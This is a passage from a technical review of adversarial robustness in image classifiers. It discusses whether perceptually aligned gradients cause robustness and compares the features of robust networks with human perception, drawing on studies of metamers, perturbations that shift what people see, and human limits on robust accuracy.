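### Where the target directions come from

An adversarially trained network is the obvious source of recognisable gradients, but its gradients also reflect which patterns it has learned are fragile. A second network trained to match them could become robust by picking up this information, whether or not people could recognise anything in the gradients. Ganz and colleagues therefore ruled out using these gradients as training targets.

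*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) had avoided a robust teacher by training a classifier until a second network could not tell its gradients from natural images. Ganz and colleagues use explicit targets instead. Three of their sources need only the training images. Each picks a representative $r_c$ of class $c$ and sets $g(x, c) = r_c - x$:

- One image uses the same arbitrary training image of the class for every $x$.
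- Class mean uses the average of all training images of the class.
- Nearest neighbour uses the image closest to $x$ in l2 distance, from a limited sample of the class.

The fourth source is a diffusion model, which can estimate scores both for a given class and for images in general. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$g(x, c) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t) = \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t),$$

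where $x_t$ is a noisy version of $x$. With too little noise the resulting directions look meaningless, and with too much they have little to do with the image, so Ganz and colleagues chose a medium level.

The diffusion targets are still partly circular. The formula describes the gradient of an ideal classifier for noisy images, and in the Gaussian problem that classifier was almost the same as the robust one. A network that matches these targets may therefore be copying a robust classifier, though one that was never trained on attacks. The three simpler sources do not have this problem.

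Ganz and colleagues first tried nearest-neighbour targets on points along a straight line in two dimensions, with clusters of the two classes alternating, so every target lies exactly along the line. A standard network put its decision boundary very close to the points, much as in the dimpled manifold model, and its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. The aligned network put its boundary farther from the points, and its accuracy under PGD was 75.5%.

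### Robust accuracy

The table gives results for real images under AutoAttack. STL is a ten-class dataset of 96-by-96-pixel photographs with only 5,000 training images. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Dataset and network | Test | Standard | Class mean | Diffusion | Adversarial, l2 | Adversarial, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 93.61% | 81.41% | 78.56% | 86.79% | 82.49% |
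| | l2 0.5 | 0.00% | 47.25% | 55.39% | 60.82% | 56.57% |
| | l-infinity 8/255 | 0.00% | 11.24% | 23.97% | 19.63% | 37.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Unaltered | 80.51% | 78.98% | 85.75% | 72.81% | 62.20% |
| | l2 0.5 | 0.87% | 13.73% | 61.02% | 42.99% | 42.80% |
| | l-infinity 8/255 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 22.1% | 8.13% | 24.62% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 82.60% | 70.66% | 74.79% | 54.99% | 54.90% |
| | l2 0.5 | 0.00% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 46.04% | 46.33% |
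| | l-infinity 4/255 | 0.00% | 33.71% | 43.53% | 23.33% | 28.30% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Unaltered | 74.36% | 58.89% | 55.94% | 58.05% | 52.92% |
| | l2 0.5 | 0.00% | 19.94% | 29.25% | 30.51% | 26.31% |
| | l-infinity 8/255 | 0.00% | 2.78% | 8.24% | 8.03% | 14.63% |

The alignment term makes classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10, even the one-image targets gave a ResNet-18 46.63% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. The diffusion targets also worked with other architectures, giving VGG networks and an MLP-Mixer 36% to 42% robust accuracy at the same budget. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and the network more robust.

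The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing where the new method wins. Adversarially trained networks correctly classified only 55% of unaltered STL images, so they had learned the task poorly. Ganz and colleagues note that adversarial training is known to need a lot of data and to work badly for vision transformers trained from scratch. They also used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all methods, but report the best $\lambda$ for each setting separately.

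Under attacks at twice the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with diffusion targets kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the network adversarially trained at l2 0.5. The paper acknowledges that adversarial training against the larger budget would probably reverse this result, but with lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

They also added the term to adversarial training. With l2 training at 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% under l2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% under l-infinity attacks. With TRADES, the training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, robust accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under the l-infinity attacks used in training and from 57.41% to 62.66% under l2 attacks. In both cases, the gain was larger against the norm not used in training.

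### Direction, length and smoothness

These experiments show that the alignment term makes networks more robust, but it may do so by making gradients shorter or smoother rather than by making them look meaningful.

Removing the off-manifold part of a gradient shortens the gradient unless the on-manifold part grows. Based on the distances Shamir and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, removing the off-manifold part completely would leave a standard network's gradient at about 16% of its original length. Short gradients are known to make a classifier more robust, so some of the benefit could come from the change in length, even though the cosine doesn't depend on length.

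The simple targets also change very slowly as the image changes. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart in l2 distance, so moving an image by 0.5 turns the direction towards a fixed representative by less than two degrees. A network that matched these directions everywhere near an image would have a nearly constant gradient there, which would make it harder to attack even if the targets didn't look like anything recognisable.

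A good control would use targets that are just as smooth but meaningless to people. Ganz and colleagues include no such control and do not report gradient lengths. Noack, Ahern and colleagues had come closer to one in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Their objective has one term for the direction of the true class's gradient and another for its length. They took most of their targets from an adversarially trained network, averaging its gradient over 50 noisy copies of each image. For the control, they shuffled the pixels of each target. They used a 40-step PGD attack.

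| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | l-infinity 4/255 | l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient length only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled targets | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |

For perturbations of 4/255, training with shuffled targets gave well over half of the improvement in robustness, so much of the improvement does not depend on what the gradient looks like. At 8/255, shuffled targets gave almost none of it, so the gradient's direction seems to matter too, particularly for larger perturbations. In a similar experiment on MNIST, shuffling more of the pixels made the gradients shorter and the network less robust. Gradient length alone cannot explain that result.

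The targets still came from a robust network, so this version of the test is circular. Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy the robust network, because averaging over noise made the targets more readable and more effective. But averaging gives the gradient of a smoothed network, which may simply be a more robust teacher. The control shuffles each target separately, which removes the targets' meaning but also makes them nearly impossible to learn.

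Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested gradient length and direction separately on ImageNet in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained vision transformers on unaltered images only. For one network, they penalized the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient. Multiplied by $\varepsilon$, this sum is roughly how much an l-infinity attack can raise the loss, so the penalty approximates adversarial training without an attack. They trained another network to align its class-score gradients with a map of the edges in the image. The last column gives the correlation between the size of the class-score gradient at each pixel and the edge map.

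| Training on ImageNet | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, l-infinity 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the 35.02% as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is striking because the edge map is the same for every class and so contains no information about what a dog or a truck looks like. But the network with the highest correlation was the least robust of the three that resisted attacks at all. Penalising the gradients' length gave more robustness and brought the gradients as close to the edges as adversarial training did. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already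 reported that shorter gradients were easier to interpret, although Ganz and colleagues write that such methods do not produce aligned gradients.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried aligning only the absolute size of the gradient with the edges. The network learned to do this by flipping the gradient's sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it did not become robust. A map of the gradient's size can therefore trace an object even when the network is easy to attack.

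### Could the gradients mislead the attack?

Ganz and colleagues used AutoAttack and large-budget attacks, which can both reveal misleading gradients, but neither check is conclusive.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a defence that gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Targeted attacks on the defended classifier produce recognisable features of the target class. The classifier also kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

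The randomness and the rule for combining predictions left the loss full of sharp spikes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a simple average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. This lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging each gradient over many random runs brought it to 27.5%, and more steps and a different loss brought it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the resulting uncertainty. They also point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

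A joint energy-based model, which generates images by following its own gradients, is a similar case. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, measured a robust accuracy of 9.92% for one such model, down from the 47.6% previously reported.

Ganz and colleagues' ResNet-18 has no random steps and no unusual rule for combining predictions, so the flaws Zhang and colleagues found do not apply to it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack also falls from 23.97% at 8/255 to 1.92% at 16/255, as expected if the attack were working. The reported robustness is probably mostly real, but an attack designed for these networks could lower the figures.

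### Aligned gradients in weakly robust networks

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found aligned gradients in networks that they did not consider very robust, three years before the work of Ganz and colleagues. For *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, they adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and tested it with ten-step PGD.

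| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks, including the one trained at 1/255, looked like they matched the image. Attacks on these networks with a budget of 32/255 made a cat look like a dog and a frog look like a deer, while the same attacks on the standard network produced noise.

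The two papers report similar robustness, though they seem to disagree about whether alignment brings it. At 8/255, Aggarwal and colleagues' networks trained at 1/255 and 2/255 kept 4.53% and 14.41% accuracy. Ganz and colleagues' ResNet-18s with the three simple kinds of target kept between 7.51% and 13.50%, under a stronger attack. Aggarwal and colleagues called such robustness low compared with full adversarial training, while Ganz and colleagues called theirs a substantial improvement over a standard network's 0%.

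Both descriptions are fair if alignment and robustness come in degrees. Slight robustness is enough to make gradients recognisable, and training for aligned gradients makes a network at least slightly robust. But recognisable gradients don't guarantee that a network will withstand perturbations of 8/255. In Ganz and colleagues' vision transformers, the simple targets visibly improved the gradients but left accuracy at about 0.2% against perturbations of that size.

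More robustness does not always bring better-aligned gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found that alignment rose and then fell as robust training got stronger. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that located birds in photographs without being trained on the birds' positions. A standard network drew an acceptable box around 60.37% of the birds, compared with 77.93% for the network with the smallest training budget and 69.93% for one with four times that budget.

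### Are aligned gradients necessary?

In principle, a robust network can have gradients that look like noise. Suppose we add $0.001 \sin(k \cdot x)$ to one of a robust network's class scores, where $k$ is a noise pattern of length 1,000,000. The score changes by at most 0.001, so nearly every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack. But the gradient now includes a noise component up to 1,000 units long, which could hide the rest of the gradient.

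Trained networks are unlikely to contain such a ripple, but they can be fairly robust without well-aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues describe the gradients of their adversarially trained STL networks as only minimally aligned. Those networks still had about 46% accuracy under l2 perturbations of size 0.5, compared with 55% on unaltered images.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Ganz and colleagues' experiment, or a counterexample aimed at it, in 2025 or 2026. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* cites the experiment as evidence that alignment can increase robustness. The closest recent method is in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which aligns a classifier's internal activations, not its gradients, with those of a diffusion model. It does this on adversarial examples during adversarial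 training, so it cannot show what alignment achieves on its own.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measured alignment differently, by comparing the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the region of pixel space that a network assigns to a class. The match was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

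## How the features of robust models compare with human perception

Most of the evidence that robust networks respond to meaningful features comes from researchers looking at pictures and judging them by eye. Experiments with human participants give a stricter test. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that non-robust features mean nothing to people, while robust ones are closer to what human vision uses. This suggestion combines three claims that need separate evidence:

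- Robust features are recognisable. If an image preserves only what a robust network responds to, people can still tell what it shows.
- People use robust features. Changing these features changes what people report seeing.
- People use no other features. Perturbations that fool standard networks have no effect on people.

### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces almost the same activations at a chosen stage of the network. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched, much as Engstrom and colleagues had inverted the penultimate layer. They kept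 a metamer only if it met both of two conditions: its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

About 20 people per experiment then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. For ten networks without adversarial training, people recognized fewer metamers at each successive stage, and their accuracy was close to chance (6.25%) at the last stages. Many of these metamers looked like noise to people, although the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs.

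An unrecognisable metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example, because it changes how a person classifies the image but not how the network does. Adversarial training does not directly penalise such metamers. For example, a network that classified every image as a dog would never change its output under attack, but its final-stage metamers could look like anything.

Adversarial training made the metamers of all five robust vision networks in the main comparison more recognisable. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect explains once other effects are set aside) above 0.85 for each network. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness term to the search for a standard network's metamers. This helped less than adversarial training did, so suppressing fine noise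 does not fully explain the improvement. Late-stage metamers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, a network's robustness was only weakly correlated with how recognisable its metamers were (0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, while the other began with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. Adversarial training makes metamers recognisable, but apparently not because it makes networks more robust.

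Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 but did better on those of robust ResNet-50s. Across all the vision networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks also recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each standard network is insensitive to some differences between images for reasons specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of this idiosyncrasy.

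Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, got a less favourable result for adversarial training. He made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. The network still classified every image correctly, but the accuracy of a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for a human viewer, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people was consistent with this. Adversarial training did not make these images harder to produce. This is compatible with the metamer result, because Borji's images had to preserve only the network's answer, whereas a metamer has to match a whole list of activations. His weaker constraint therefore allows more images that people cannot recognise.

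### Changing what people see

People may recognise a feature without relying on it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether robust features influence human judgments by showing people images made by attacking networks. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories.

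The main l2 perturbation budget was 30, ten times the training budget of the most effective robust ResNet-50. A perturbation this large can change every pixel value by about 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so it is visible. But it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random perturbations of this size do not affect what people see in an image.

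Untargeted attacks on the robust network led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time, while attacks on a standard network had very little effect. With targeted attacks, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so the perturbations did not merely make the images unreadable. The untargeted result alone could not establish this, because random guessing among nine categories would also be wrong 89% of the time. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same perturbation budget, had no effect.

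The attack also worked from unusual starting points. People chose the target category 55% of the time when the attack started from miscellaneous pictures collected online, and 70% when it started from pure noise.

People were still less sensitive than the networks, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network of the same kind needed. Networks trained at a budget of 1 produced weaker effects on people than those trained at 3, and raising the budget to 10 did not strengthen the effects further.

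If people use these features, strengthening those of the correct class should help them classify images. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to alter images in ways that raised the score of their true class. In the first experiment, 62 people sorted photographs into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on images altered with an l2 budget of 20. Three ordinary image-enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, made larger changes to the pixels but did not improve accuracy. None of the conditions used a standard network to guide the changes, but Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that doing so would have had little effect.

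Talbot and colleagues then taught people to distinguish four moth species or four kinds of skin lesion. Some learners saw enhanced images, with the strongest enhancement at the start. Others saw images that the robust network scored as easy. Everyone took the final test on randomly chosen, unaltered images. Most conditions had about 30 participants.

| Training images | Moths (chance 25%) | Skin lesions (chance 25%) |
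|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy images, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Easy images, shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easy, both in order | 60% | 47% |

These learners, like the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on altered images, were tested on unaltered ones. Enhancement alone improved the learners' accuracy, so it must have drawn their attention to something that natural images also contain. In one moth species, for example, it enlarged the distinctive wing spots.

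The enhancement could also have helped by removing distractions. In one photograph of an antelope, it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo in the background. Choosing easy images without altering them worked about as well, so learners may simply benefit from clearer examples. Strong enhancement also made benign moles look too much alike, hiding variation that a doctor needs to know about.

### A human limit on robust accuracy

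If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, the original labels of some attacked images in a robustness benchmark are no longer correct. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested this with the CIFAR-10 images that its best model misclassified under l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. Three members of the research team viewed the images.

The three people averaged about 64% on these images. If they had classified all the other attacked test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. The study separately extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computation, and found that it also levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the study equates to some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors.

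The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but both are rough. The human estimate comes from three viewers and assumes they would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 images they did not see. The attack did not cause all of their errors, since they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. And the attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how accurate people would be against an attack designed for them.

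The types of error are more informative. The study counted an image as valid if one person confidently gave the original label, or if at least two of the four viewers (including GPT-4) gave it. Of the 727 images that failed this test, 39% (about 280) were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. The rest no longer showed any clear object. The deceptive images are like those Gaziv and colleagues produced on purpose, but with smaller perturbations. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would be marked wrong on them.

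Leaving out the invalid images, whose labels are unclear, raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%. These images therefore account for only part of the gap between the model's accuracy and 100%.

### Do perturbations for standard networks affect people?

Researchers have disagreed about whether people can make sense of images that fool standard networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for images resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak and depended on the choice of images and answer options. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell to near chance. They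 attributed much of what remained to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

Many of those images were abstract patterns or had obvious alterations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) instead used photographs with perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness steps, made to fool several networks at once. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and picked the one that looked more like a given class. Both copies clearly showed the same object, so only the perturbations could guide the choice.

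| What the two copies contained | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Another object made more cat-like, and the same object made more truck-like | 389 | 55% to 57% |

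The classes in the table are examples, and each experiment used several. The last comparison is the most convincing. People's choices between the same two pictures shifted when the question changed from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like", so they were not just picking the sharper or less distorted one.

The effect is real but very small. With the smallest perturbation, people's choices matched the predicted direction 52% of the time in the last comparison. A network that was not used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time.

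Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their finding contradicts the claim that perturbations for standard networks have no effect on people, but it does not show that people use non-robust features. The effect could come from small shifts in robust features, like the leakage that Goh described. If a perturbation makes the outline in one copy of an image slightly more cat-like, a person who relies only on outlines might prefer that copy to another when nothing else distinguishes them.

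Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They asked 396 people to choose between perturbations made with a convolutional network and with a network based on self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers. People clearly preferred the self-attention network's perturbations, which contained stronger edges. For individual pairs, they also tended to choose the perturbation with more edge structure (a correlation of 0.16).

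One could distinguish between the two explanations by removing from each perturbation whatever also affects a robust network, then testing whether the remainder still influences people. The experiment also provides little evidence about adversarial bugs, because a perturbation that has to fool several networks will mostly exclude quirks specific to one network.

### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

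Even if people use robust features, robust classifiers might also use others, or combine the same ones differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* searched for images that expose such differences. It compared four robust ImageNet classifiers two at a time, giving each classifier in a pair a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An evolutionary search adjusted an image generator's input until each classifier preferred its own target for the generated image. The generator kept the images object-like so that people could judge them sensibly.

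Sixty people each viewed a share of 1,008 such images and chose between the two target classes, with ten people judging each image. On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other viewers matched the same people's answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten viewers gave the same answer.

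The experiment's design partly determines these figures. The two classifiers being compared always disagreed, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers had to be close to 50%. A single human-like classifier could still have scored much higher. In a simulation, a classifier whose predictions matched human judgments scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images made to target it, far above any of the four.

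The results for 17 other robust classifiers are easier to interpret because these classifiers had no role in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time and pairs of classifiers 67.2%. Robust classifiers therefore share some of people's judgments on these images, but they differ from one another about as much as they differ from people.

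These images are deliberately difficult, so the figures do not describe agreement on ordinary photographs. The study also did not test standard classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought the models closer to people. It cites an earlier experiment by Tal Golan and colleagues that compared standard and robust networks with people on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the two kinds of network disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one.

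*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found an advantage for adversarial training, in tests that placed geometric masks over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. An adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 was much more robust to the masks than it was before fine-tuning, while the accuracy of the other models often dropped sharply even at the easy level.

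However, agreement with human viewers does not seem to rise steadily with robustness. Among the 17 additional classifiers, neither robust accuracy, accuracy on unaltered images, nor size significantly predicted it, though a sample of 17 would reveal only a fairly strong relation.
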